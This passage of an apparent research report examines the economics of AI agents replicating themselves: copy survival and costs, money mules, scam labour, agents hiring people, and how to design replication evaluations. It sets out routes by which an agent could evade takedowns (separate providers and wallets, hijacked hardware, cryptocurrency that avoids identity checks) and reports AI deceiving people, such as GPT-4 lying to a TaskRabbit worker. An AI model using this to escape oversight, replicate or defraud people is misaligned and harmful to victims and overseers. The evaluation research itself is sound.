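| Mean life | Replacement cost per day | Income needed per day | At $70 a day, the number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 days (phishing sites, Lee and colleagues) | $133 | $181 | Halves every 2 days |
| 5 days (illustration) | $60 | $108 | Halves every 5 to 6 days |
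| 20 days (illustration) | $15 | $63 | Doubles every 30 days |
| 26 days (bought Google accounts) | $11 | $59 | Doubles every 20 days |

The formula should use the mean life, because a few long-lived copies can pay for many that fail early. Using the median life of phishing sites instead would raise the required income from $181 to about $1,367 a day. But an agent with a single copy can't rely on the average. At $70 a day, it would take about 14 days to save $300 for a second copy. With a mean life of 20 days and a constant failure rate, it would have about a 50% chance of lasting that long.

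The condition is hard to meet at current incomes. The agent that reportedly earned $200 in a week by publishing blog posts made about $29 a day, less than the $48 a day it costs to run each copy in this example. If *r* is below *c*, copies lose money however long they last. At the lower A100 rent of $24 a day, that income would cover the rent, but copies would have to last more than 65 days on average for their number to grow.

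An agent that hijacks machines pays no rent, so if it has no other running costs, it needs only *r* > *dK*. If breaking in also costs almost nothing, the group can grow with very little income, and its growth depends mainly on whether copies can find and take over new machines faster than defenders remove them.

#### What the formula leaves out

The formula works best for a large group whose copies fail independently. Copies that share a cloud account, a wallet or a supplier of stolen accounts may all fail together. Suppose each copy in a group earns $70 a day and the group has the same 20-day mean life, but all its copies fail at once. After 60 days, the average number of copies across many such groups would have grown about fourfold, which satisfies the growth condition. But about 95% of the groups would have no copies left, while each survivor would have about 80 times as many as it started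 with.

Agents can reduce this risk by using separate accounts and providers, but that raises *K*. They would also need to keep the model's files and the keys to their money where a single takedown can't reach them, or they could lose both when a server is seized.

The formula also treats *d* and *K* as fixed, although an agent could learn from its failures, as DDoS operators seem to have done. The median time between registering a new web address and reopening fell from eight hours after the first wave to two hours after the second. The share of seized addresses registered in the US also fell, from 88% to 69%. These samples are small, and the second wave mostly hit experienced operators. Still, an agent could learn which providers suspend accounts slowly and prepare replacements in advance.

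Defenders also learn, and they have more reason to act as the group grows. At $70 a day, growth stops once the mean life falls below about 14 days. The group might settle at a stable size if failures rise gradually with the number of copies, but it could grow quickly and then collapse if defenders notice late and suspend everything at once.

Testers could include these effects by running a task for several simulated weeks, suspending some accounts individually and others in groups, and making suspensions more frequent as the number of copies rises. The score should be the number of copies still running at the end and the money they have left after paying for all replacements.

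## The human labour that underground markets still need

Replacing a lost account or server often takes human work. Somebody has to show their face to a bank, lend an account that can receive money, or answer a suspicious victim's messages. An AI agent can do some of this work itself, but for the rest it has to hire people or trick them into helping, which costs money and gives them a chance to betray it.

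Some of these jobs need only text or a voice, but others need a real person's name and documents, or someone physically present at a particular place.

| Job | What the work needs | Does AI do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Scam conversation | Text, with occasional video calls | Partly: AI drafts and translates many messages, but people usually send them |
| Persuading the victim to pay | Text and quick judgement | Mostly people |
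| Recruiting mules and other workers | Text and voice | Within reach: software already posts job adverts |
| Customer support | Text | Within reach |
| System maintenance | Typed commands | Largely within reach: agents install and repair software in tests |
| Standing in at an identity check | Legal presence and often a face | AI can imitate a face but has no legal identity |
| Money mule | Legal presence, and bodily presence to handle cash | No |
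| Collecting cash or parcels | Bodily presence | No, but an agent can advertise for someone to do it |

### Why thieves needed mules more than passwords

By 2011, criminals were stealing far more bank passwords than they seemed able to use. One network of infected computers had collected 8,310 in ten days, or about 303,000 a year at that rate. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, argued that thieves had plenty of passwords but too few money mules.

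The argument starts with a US consumer protection rule that limits a customer's loss from online bank fraud to $50. Most banks refund the full loss. If anyone with a password could send money out of an account irreversibly and without a trace, customers could empty their own accounts, blame a thief and collect a refund. Banks can afford to promise refunds only because they can usually reverse a payment made with only a password.

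A thief therefore needs someone to turn a reversible payment into an irreversible one. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to a mule. The mule keeps $900 as commission, then shows identification and signs to wire the remaining $8,100 to the thief. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. In the end, the mule loses the $8,100 that the thief gains.

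Each mule is also useful only briefly, because banks freeze accounts that receive stolen money. Florêncio and Herley cite the journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules and found that most received only one transfer. At that rate, using every password from the one network would have taken about 300,000 mules a year. Cisco estimated that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every available mule.

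Prices fit this explanation. Sellers charged no more than about 5% of an account's balance for its login. Few people would sell at that price if they could easily empty the account themselves.

This explains the low prices well, but it doesn't measure how scarce mules were. The prices came from adverts, and Cisco's ratio was one company's estimate. Florêncio and Herley also name banks' fraud detection as a possible bottleneck. They had been more definite in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), where they wrote that mule recruitment "appears the true bottleneck in online fraud". They later softened a related claim, that thieves pillage the mules' accounts. In the early version of the password article they promised to "demonstrate" this, but the abstract of the magazine version, *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?*, uses "suggests".

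The argument covers only thefts from the bank accounts of US consumers, not payments in cryptocurrency, which are irreversible from the start.

### Are mules still scarce?

Criminals now recruit money mules in large numbers. The European Money Mule Action, a yearly operation by police and banks, identified 18,351 mules and 324 recruiters in 2021, according to the European Banking Federation. It identified 8,755 mules and 222 recruiters in 2022 (European Banking Federation, 2022), and 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters in 2023 (European Banking Federation, *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*).

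That is between 23 and 57 mules per recruiter. The real ratio may be lower, because investigators can use bank records to find mules more easily than recruiters. Still, one recruiter seems able to supply dozens of accounts.

British figures are harder to interpret. The FCA's *Proceeds of fraud*, a review by the UK's financial regulator, cites more than 39,000 accounts that firms reported in 2022 as linked to mule activity. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) counts over 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier. People under 30 accounted for 57% of the cases.

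Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) attributes some of the increase to better detection and a new category for filing mule cases. The comparison also starts from a low point, because filings had fallen 17% in the first half of 2025. Analysts quoted in Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* attributed that fall to new guidance on treating vulnerable customers carefully. If both percentages cover the same kind of case, filings rose about 40% over two years (0.83 × 1.69 ≈ 1.40).

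These counts don't show how much mules earn or how many transfers each one makes, which would be better evidence of scarcity. During the 2021 European operation, banks reported 7,000 fraudulent transactions, and the operation prevented €67.5 million in losses. If those losses came from the same transactions, a rough estimate of the value of each transfer is €9,600. A decade earlier, Krebs had estimated that a mule was worth slightly less than $10,000 to a gang.

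The imaginary agent with $100 can afford a mule much more easily than a bought bank account, because the mule takes a commission from the stolen money instead of being paid upfront. But if most mules still handle only one transfer, the agent needs a new recruit for nearly every fraud.

Whether AI would ease a shortage of money mules depends on why they are scarce. Recruiters often invent an employer and offer easy work from home, so recruiting takes mostly writing and persuasion. If mules are scarce because recruiters have too little time, AI could recruit many more. It would help much less if few people are willing to do the work or gullible enough to be tricked into it, or if banks freeze accounts faster than anyone can replace them. In those cases, AI might attract more applicants without helping criminals withdraw much more money.

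### The boring work behind illicit services

Criminals who rent out tools and servers have to keep them running. Collier, Clayton and colleagues studied this work in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), using the University of Cambridge's archives of forum posts and chat messages, and found that much of it resembles ordinary office work. Their summary of the same title on Light Blue Touchpaper (2020) lists keeping customers happy, avoiding the police, responding when a hosting company bans the service, and enforcing the service's own rules.

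The websites that sell DDoS attacks still need people to run them. *How cybercrime has become boring work*, a blog post about the research, describes services with more than a dozen websites to maintain and test. Some also offer customer support through a ticketing system or live chat. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, the shift to this kind of work has caused serious problems in communities that still see themselves as hackers.

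A person may get bored and quit after months of answering angry customers at night, but boredom probably doesn't limit an AI agent in the same way, because a language model can write the thousandth reply as easily as the first. The agent is limited by cost and reliability, since it has to pay for computing power while it watches for problems, and small mistakes can add up over weeks. Customers may also try to manipulate it, as Anthropic's staff did with the shopkeeping agent. If a hosting company bans the service, the agent may need a new account and face the identity problem again.

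AI could weaken any defence that relies on people giving up because the work is too much effort. After the FBI seized 48 attack-for-hire sites in 2022, 23 never came back. Some operators may have stopped because they feared prison, and others because rebuilding a site and winning back its customers wasn't worth the effort. An AI agent that could do the rebuilding would remove much of the second reason, whether it was working for human criminals or for itself.

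### Scams conducted by text

Romance-baiting scams are a useful test of how much fraud AI can take over, because the scammers do most of the work by text. They befriend or court a stranger for weeks, then persuade them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gangs run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to write the messages.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Most were low-level scammers who had survived trafficking, but 30 had more senior or specialist roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. They used insiders' accounts, floor plans and staffing data to map one division in Myanmar with about 300 people. They found that 87% of the staff contacted victims and won their trust. The other 13% managed the operation,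 ran its technology, laundered money, and took over each victim when it was time for the victim to invest.

The 87% is the share of staff in a single division, so other gangs may differ. It isn't the share of frauds that AI could complete. If AI replaced that 87% of staff, about 39 of the division's 300 people would remain, and the division could still defraud only as many victims as they could handle.

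#### How the gangs use AI

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 into 2025 reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They mostly copied text in and out of it to polish or translate messages, or to draft replies from the chat history. Gangs also routinely used face-swapping software for short video calls with victims.

Fewer than 35% of these insiders described experiments with further automation, such as having AI write the opening messages or letting one worker run several AI-assisted chats at once. Gressel and colleagues received no reports of AI handling the whole trust-building stage or an entire scam. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

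That comparison doesn't apply to a self-replicating agent, which has no captive workers and already pays to run its model. One model can handle many conversations, so each extra victim might cost the agent little. The slow adoption by gangs is therefore weak evidence that an agent would find this work unprofitable.

#### AI against human operators

Gressel and colleagues also compared an AI agent with human operators. Twenty-two volunteers completed a week of WhatsApp conversations with two partners, one human and one AI, without knowing that either was an AI. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for most of the conversation. Its scaffolding added typing delays and small errors, summarised each day's messages for the agent to refer to later, and restarted conversations that had gone quiet.

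On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also sent the AI most of their messages and reported trusting it more, with one calling it "a very good listener".

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. The two partners also recommended different apps. The volunteers had agreed to chat with both for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real scammer has to find strangers who will reply. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

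The experiment is fairly good evidence that AI can build trust over a week, and today's models would probably do better. But it is much weaker evidence about whether an agent could get paid. Insiders said that gangs leave the final stage to their most skilled people, because one mistake could waste weeks of preparation. An income task that stops once the victim trusts the agent would leave out the most important part, which is getting the payment.

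Content filters are unlikely to stop the earlier stages of a romance-baiting scam, because friendly messages look harmless until somebody asks for money. Gressel and colleagues tried three popular filters on romance-baiting conversations, and none flagged any of them.

### When AI agents hire people

An agent can pay a person to do what it can't do itself. In an early case that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 was being tested when it got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that hiring people gives an agent every physical ability a person has, such as driving a car or moving objects, and could therefore let it commit physical crimes.

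Some websites now offer this kind of help directly to AI agents. The best known, RentAHuman, opened in February 2026 and lets software post jobs, choose workers and pay them through escrow. It advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles, but there is much less evidence of completed work.

Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 job adverts from the site two weeks after it opened (*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, 2026). The median pay was $25 per worker. Requesters posted 99 of the adverts through a software connection instead of the website. Some of these were posted seconds apart, which suggests automation, but a person could still have been directing the software.

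Some requesters wanted help with the same things criminals buy in underground markets. Mehta and Deshkumar found eight adverts for opening accounts or similar fraud, which offered a median of $13, far more than the typical price of a phone verification. Four offered a median of $60 an hour for someone to stand in for another person professionally, for example in job interviews. The adverts don't show whether anyone did the work, or what it would cost to get a person through a bank's identity check.

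The site could refuse many of these adverts. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 adverts, only one of them harmless. But they tested the rules on adverts they had already studied, and requesters could word new adverts to avoid being flagged.

#### How often anyone does the work

Requesters had marked 37 of the 303 jobs as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired. These figures don't give a reliable completion rate, because requesters could close jobs themselves and some may have hired people elsewhere. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as an advert required and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid.

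YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 981 adverts from May 31, of which requesters had cancelled 531 (54%). All but one were on RentAHuman. The other was on one of two smaller sites, where a check in August found only four adverts in total. Hiring through a site made for agents may therefore mean depending on a single company.

YeckehZaare was left with 779 jobs after excluding promotions and offers of services. Of these, 48.5% required physical action and 30.9% required workers to prove who they were. The site labelled the requester as an agent or bot for only 71. Those labels are unreliable, since in February the site had labelled nearly every requester human, including all those who used a software connection.

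Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a software company's summary of an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit, reports that data downloaded from the site in February showed no completed bookings. More than 400,000 of about 500,000 profiles were duplicates. The site may have become more active since then. Its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, describes live projects, including a laundromat managed by an AI.

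Individual workers have had trouble getting paid. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that a WIRED reporter offered to work for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days. When he hesitated over a delivery, one agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

In March, another agent offered a man $270 to release a lobster into the sea and film it. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human...* that the man complained he had not been paid, while the agent's human handlers said they had sent the money. The agent couldn't view the video, so its handlers had to tell it that the moment of release was missing. A model that can process video might have noticed this itself, but it would still have to judge whether the footage was genuine.

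### What hired people can do to the agent

Hiring people exposes the agent to theft. A mule who knows that the $9,000 is stolen can keep all of it instead of $900, and the agent can't complain to the police. A gang can promise more work or threaten violence, as the compounds do to their workers. An AI agent can do both, but it would struggle to carry out a physical threat.

If an agent instead deceives the mule into thinking the money belongs to an employer, the mule is more likely to forward it, but also more likely to report the scheme when the bank takes the $9,000 back. Workers can also make mistakes, fail to turn up, or send false proof that they did the job.

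These risks grow with each hire. If each person had an independent 5% chance of causing a failure that ends the operation, the agent would have only a 36% chance of getting through 20 hires without one (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). It could reach 20 hires quickly if mules usually handle one transfer each.

Testers could include this in an evaluation by having consenting volunteers play the workers and secretly instructing a few to steal test money, fake their proof or report the agent. The agent would pass only if it got the work done without losing more than it could afford.

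An informer may still do less damage to an AI agent than to a gang. The police can arrest a gang's recruiter, and fear of arrest may stop others from taking the job. An agent that loses an account can open another, as long as its messages and payments don't lead investigators to the server it runs on or the wallet that pays for it.

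## Ranking evaluation tasks by the bottleneck they measure

An evaluator can't test every step of replication equally well, so it helps to know which steps hold an agent back. Google DeepMind has faced the same problem with cyberattacks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) used incident records and expert interviews to find the attack stages that required the most time, effort and skill. They then aimed their tests at those stages and asked how much an AI model could reduce those requirements.

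The researchers found separate scores for each bottleneck more informative than a single score. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of their 50 challenges, but its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and similar skills and only 6% on exploiting flaws.

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates are subjective. For replication, market prices can replace some of the guesswork, because an agent doesn't need a skill if it can cheaply buy the result.

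### A procedure for ranking tasks

For each evaluation task, the evaluator should:

1. Find the effective price of buying the result from someone else. If nobody has tested the price, record it as unknown.
2. List what the testers supplied for free, since a pass provides no evidence that the agent could get those things.
3. Assume the agent always succeeds at the task, and work out how much that would change the growth condition.

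A task matters most when the agent can't buy the result cheaply and perfect success would make a large difference.

The growth condition requires each copy to earn more than it costs to run and replace. The blogging agent reportedly earned $29 a day. A copy with that income would lose $34 a day if it paid $48 a day for a GPU and $15 a day for replacements, assuming a mean life of 20 days.

This calculation can put an upper bound on how much a skill matters before anyone runs a test. Even if the agent could replace every failed copy for free, it would save only $15 a day and still lose $19 a day. The table applies the procedure to seven tasks, using this example.

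| Task | Price of buying the result | Supplied by testers | Most that perfect success adds per copy per day | Evidence of a real bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a wallet | Free | A virtual machine | $0 | **None.** Nobody can refuse, and an empty wallet buys nothing |
| Set up a server on a supplied account | Free, using an ordinary script | The account and its permissions | About $0.10 | **None.** Testers supplied the part a provider could refuse |
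| Defeat a bank's identity check | No tested price | Not published | $29, if all income depends on the account | **Strong**, provisionally. A buyer may fail a repeated check |
| Phish a password | Up to about 5% of the account's balance | Email account, debit card, simulated victim | Little without a way to cash out | **Weak.** Only the web-hosting sign-up tests a refusal |
| Earn from a standing start | Not for sale | In one trial, $1,000, a bank account, a card and hosting | More than the $34 shortfall | **Strong.** Without income, copies only spend what they started with |
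| Run a model on unfamiliar hardware | No tested price | Devices that needed no password | $48, if the device is fast enough for paid work | **Strong**, but only for hijacked devices |
| Replace suspended accounts | Cents to $1.50 with a phone check; no tested price for banks | Depends on the task | $15 if copies last 20 days | **Weak**, unless suspensions are frequent |

The server task gets a low rating because Dogariu and Pouwelse's servers set up their own successors without a language model. An agent that can't set up a server itself could run a similar script. If having the skill saved an hour on a $2-an-hour GPU at each setup, it would be worth about 10 cents a day over a 20-day life. A phone verification task would rate no higher, since a working verification costs at most about $2.

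The rating for bank checks is the least certain. If a verified account had an effective price of $40 and lasted as long as the copy, passing the check unaided would save only $2 a day, and the rating would fall to weak. But $40 is a large share of the imaginary agent's first $100, so evaluators should state how much money the agent starts with whenever they call a skill a bottleneck.

An agent running on hijacked hardware would not pay rent, which would turn the example's daily loss of $34 into a surplus of $14. But hijacked television boxes are so slow that the agent would probably lose most of its income too. A hardware task should therefore measure whether the new copy starts and how much useful work it can do.

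Replacing accounts matters much more when they don't last, and a task with no suspensions can't test whether an agent could cope with losing them.

### One chain with numbers

The growth condition describes copies that are already running, but the imaginary agent first has to get from $100 to a second copy. The table gives an illustrative chance of success at each step, first with accounts supplied by testers and then without them. The last two columns vary one chance at a time and keep the others at their values in the third column.

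| Step | Accounts supplied | Agent obtains accounts | Range tested | Overall chance across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get accounts for working and being paid | 100% | 60% | 21–90% | 0.7–2.8% |
| Earn $300 before the money runs out | 10% | 10% | 1–50% | 0.2–9.5% |
| Keep the payment | 100% | 70% | 39–97% | 1.1–2.6% |
| Rent a GPU | 100% | 50% | 10–90% | 0.4–3.4% |
| Install and start the copy | 90% | 90% | 70–100% | 1.5–2.1% |
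| **All five steps** | **9%** | **1.9%** | | |

If testers also supplied a card with enough money on it, the agent would only have to install the copy, and its chance of success would be 90%. The same agent could score 90%, 9% or 2% depending on what testers gave it. A report that said only that the agent "rented a server and copied itself" could describe any of the three tests.

The assumption about income affects the result most. The overall chance is 50 times as high with the high value for income as with the low one, compared with nine times for renting a GPU and about four for getting accounts. This is partly because the range for income is so wide. The range for accounts comes from phone verifications and the range for payments from the share of fraud losses that banks froze, but the ranges for the other three steps are guesses. Income would still matter most if the evaluator instead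 set the chance of each step to 100% in turn. Doing this for income would raise the overall chance tenfold, to 19%, while doing it for GPU rental would only double it.

Identity matters more than its row shows, because a legal identity would help the agent open accounts, keep its payments and rent a GPU. If the agent could do all three without difficulty, its overall chance of success would rise from 1.9% to 9%. An evaluator who tests the three steps separately could miss their combined effect.

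Starting money has an even larger effect. An agent with several thousand dollars could skip earning and would need only an account, a GPU and a working installation. Its chance of making one copy would be 27% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9). But if the original and the copy both still lost money, they would eventually shut down, like the media servers that had only a lump sum, and a test that stops at the first copy would not detect this.

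Three independent tries at getting accounts and three at renting a GPU would also raise the agent's overall chance from 1.9% to about 5%. The agent would have to pay for those tries, though, and $100 might not be enough.

### Better tasks that harm nobody

*SOCK*'s replication tests exclude acquiring money and computing power because finance and procurement are complex to simulate. Several research groups have since built simulated businesses that evaluators could adapt. *Business Arena* (2026) points out that simplified markets are easier to score but leave out much of what makes real business difficult, such as hidden information and the lack of a single correct course of action.

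#### A market with cheating sellers

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year. Each model started with ¥100,000 and could buy stock from 576 suppliers, 152 of which were fraudulent. Some of these overcharged or demanded membership fees. Others sent faulty goods, or only 60–70% of what the agent had paid for.

Fixed rules set the suppliers' prices and decide which offers they accept, while a language model only writes their messages. This design is worth copying because if a language model also made the decisions, a persuasive agent might talk a seller into an absurd price, and the test would partly measure how well the agent can manipulate a chatbot.

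OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money, finishing with an average of about ¥1.43 million, but it spent 18% of its stock budget with fraudulent suppliers and ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.7 spent only 0.1% with them and ranked near the middle on money. A model could therefore make a profit without avoiding fraud, probably because the fraudulent suppliers still delivered most of the goods.

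A replication task should leave less room for error. The agent should start with much less money, some sellers should deliver nothing, and the agent should have to get its own account for receiving payments, whereas Fan and colleagues supplied one. It should also meet the same sellers more than once. Of the 1,141 deals that models made with fraudulent suppliers, 943 were for an item the model bought from the same supplier at least twice.

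#### Accounts suspended midway

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a replication test in which an automated process periodically scales down the agent's services to reclaim resources. Testers could make this more realistic by also suspending the agent's account, so that the agent has to persuade a provider to accept it again.

The mock provider could make group suspensions realistic by linking accounts that share a payment method or submit nearly identical applications, then closing all the linked accounts at once. An agent that had put all its copies on linked accounts would lose every copy, even if it had passed every sign-up check.

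#### Profit and loss over weeks

Qu and colleagues argue that the field lacks benchmarks that measure both an agent's revenue and its operating costs. *E-Commerce Bench* partly fills this gap by charging for stock, storage and delivery, but it doesn't charge for running the model. A replication task should deduct that cost too, since the agent would have to pay it.

The task should also include delays in payment. In *E-Commerce Bench*, money from sales stays in escrow for nine days, and the agent then has to withdraw it. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, including two GPT-5.5 runs that went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue had settled. Across all runs, agents had overdrawn bank accounts on 177 days. On 66 of those days, they had enough money in another account to cover the shortfall but had not withdrawn it.

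Averages can hide these failures. GPT-5.5 finished with an average of ¥702,000 even though two of its five runs went bankrupt. Testers should report how many runs go bankrupt as well as the average profit.

Evaluations should calculate profit from transaction records instead of asking the agent. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had six agents trade in a simulated coffee supply chain for 90 days, and also tested whether agents inflate their results under pressure to meet performance targets.

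*E-Commerce Bench* uses simulated time, in which sending a message takes 30 minutes of a ten-hour working day and checking a balance takes ten. This makes a year-long test practical, but it removes much of an AI agent's speed advantage. A replication task could instead simulate only the time spent waiting for other people and deliveries, and count the model's own work at its real speed and cost.

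#### Hired people who fail to deliver

Mehta and Deshkumar's data from a site where AI agents hire people suggest that finding applicants is fairly easy. The median advert attracted 29 applications. Yet 55% of the jobs were still open, and requesters had cancelled another 17%. These figures come from a single day, so workers may have completed some of the open jobs later.

A task in which volunteers play the workers should therefore give the agent plenty of applicants and make it hard to tell who is reliable. Testers should vary the failure rate because the site's records don't show how often hired workers fail.

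Evaluators could run any of these tasks twice, once with accounts supplied and once with the agent having to get them from the mock market. The difference between the two scores would measure how much the supplied accounts helped. In the chain above, the scores would be 9% and 1.9%.

### The legal and ethical limits of testing in real markets

Researchers can sometimes buy from real sellers responsibly, as in the Twitter account purchases of 2012–13, which had the company's permission. SC Magazine reports that the researchers spent just under $5,000. That equals about 1–4% of the $127,000 to $459,000 that Thomas and colleagues estimate the sellers earned. Twitter learned enough from the purchases to suspend most of the accounts those sellers had registered.

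A bank's permission wouldn't be enough to justify buying a verified account, because the bank can't consent on behalf of a person whose identity the seller has stolen or borrowed. The purchase could also encourage the seller to find another victim.

The law adds further limits, which vary between countries. A platform's permission doesn't make it legal to handle stolen data or pay a seller under sanctions. The United States has sanctioned Xinbi Guarantee, for example, so even a small test payment there could break American law. Researchers need legal advice before they buy anything, and an ethics review if the purchase could affect other people.

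Letting an AI agent do the buying adds another problem, because the agent may choose whom to contact and what to offer. Human overseers, like those Kinniment and colleagues used, can prevent harm, but they slow the agent down and keep testers from seeing what it would do unsupervised.

If Uuk and colleagues are right that responsible experiments on the most dangerous abilities may never be fully realistic, the lack of a realistic demonstration is not evidence that agents lack the ability. They recommend more realistic test environments, plus monitoring and incident reports after companies release their models. But they warn that the most serious incidents may be impossible to detect or recover from, so monitoring can't replace testing.

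A practical compromise is to study the market and the agent separately. Researchers can record prices, suspensions and failed purchases in real markets without an AI agent, and testers can use those figures in a mock market. For example, they could charge the phone verification prices that the University of Cambridge published. The mock market would need regular updates and would leave out any trick that researchers had not observed.

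Testers can also publish more about their tasks without helping criminals. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could say whether the agent received documents, money or an existing account, which would make its scores much easier to interpret.

### Do human criminals' difficulties carry over to AI?

Most of the evidence used in this procedure is about human criminals, and some of it applies to AI agents better than the rest. Figures on how banks, providers and sellers treat their customers probably apply well, because a bank can recall a fraudulent payment whether a person or a program arranged it, and a dishonest seller will take money from either.

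Figures that depend on a criminal's own time and effort apply less well to agents. A person might abandon a scheme that needs 500 applications, while an agent could submit them all for the cost of running its model. A low success rate per attempt is therefore less reassuring than it looks. If each application independently has a 1% chance of success, 500 would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. But a provider that recognises the applications as related could reject them all.

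#### Parallel copies and correlated failures

Parallel copies raise the same issue. In the chain calculation, an agent that had to obtain its own accounts had a 1.9% chance of making a second copy. If 100 such agents tried independently, there would be an 85% chance that at least one succeeded. They would need $100 each, or $10,000 altogether. But if they all made the same mistake, the chance that any succeeded could be as low as 1.9%.

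Copies of one model have the same weights and often the same scaffolding, so they may choose the same seller, write similar applications or fall for the same scam. Twitter's suspension of accounts from 27 sellers shows how vulnerable similar accounts can be. Thomas and colleagues report that those sellers had registered 10–20% of all the accounts Twitter later flagged for spam.

*E-Commerce Bench* suggests that copies of a model behave neither identically nor fully independently. Two of the five GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on the same day of the simulated year, while the other three did well enough to give the model the third-highest average. All five runs used the same simulated market, so this is only rough evidence about copies that face different customers and sellers.

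Shared money creates another common weakness. Qu and colleagues note that copies that share one wallet all depend on whoever controls it. Separate wallets avoid this, but each copy then has less money to survive a bad week.

#### Patience without learning

Patience should help an agent most if it learns from its failures. People who buy from criminals can learn whom to trust, but the models in *E-Commerce Bench* showed little sign of such learning. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers accounted for a larger share of completed negotiations later in the year than earlier. Sixteen models paid more when they bought an item again from the same honest supplier than they would have if their past prices had come in a random order.

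Memory limits may have been part of the problem. The test deleted older messages once the conversation got too long, and agents could keep only 20 permanent notes, which they rarely used. Better scaffolding might fix this. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview did improve over the year, although it comes from the same company as the benchmark. Newer models may also do better, so evaluators should measure learning directly instead of assuming that an agent will improve because it can keep working.

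#### Identity and reliance on others

A lack of legal identity may make some tasks harder for an AI agent than for a human criminal. Even an inexperienced fraudster has a name and a face, and may already have a bank account. They can use these for honest work or to start a fraud, although this makes them easier to catch. The agent has to find a substitute first, so human criminals' success rates may overstate its chances at this step.

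Cryptocurrency reduces this disadvantage. Qu and colleagues point to services that already accept it as payment for model use and computing power. If the agent can earn and spend cryptocurrency without an identity check, the trouble human criminals have with banks is much less relevant. A useful test would therefore let the agent look for such a route, but also include some providers that ask for identification.

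Reliance on other people is harder to judge. An AI agent needs someone else for physical work that a human criminal could do alone, and each helper might cheat the agent or report it. But Mehta and Deshkumar argue that websites where agents hire people make recruiting accomplices much easier. An agent can post a job through software, offer escrow and hide the purpose of the work, without knowing anyone on an underground forum.

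These websites may make helpers easier to find but no more reliable. An evaluator could therefore let the agent recruit faster than a human criminal would, while still testing how it copes with people who take the money and disappear.
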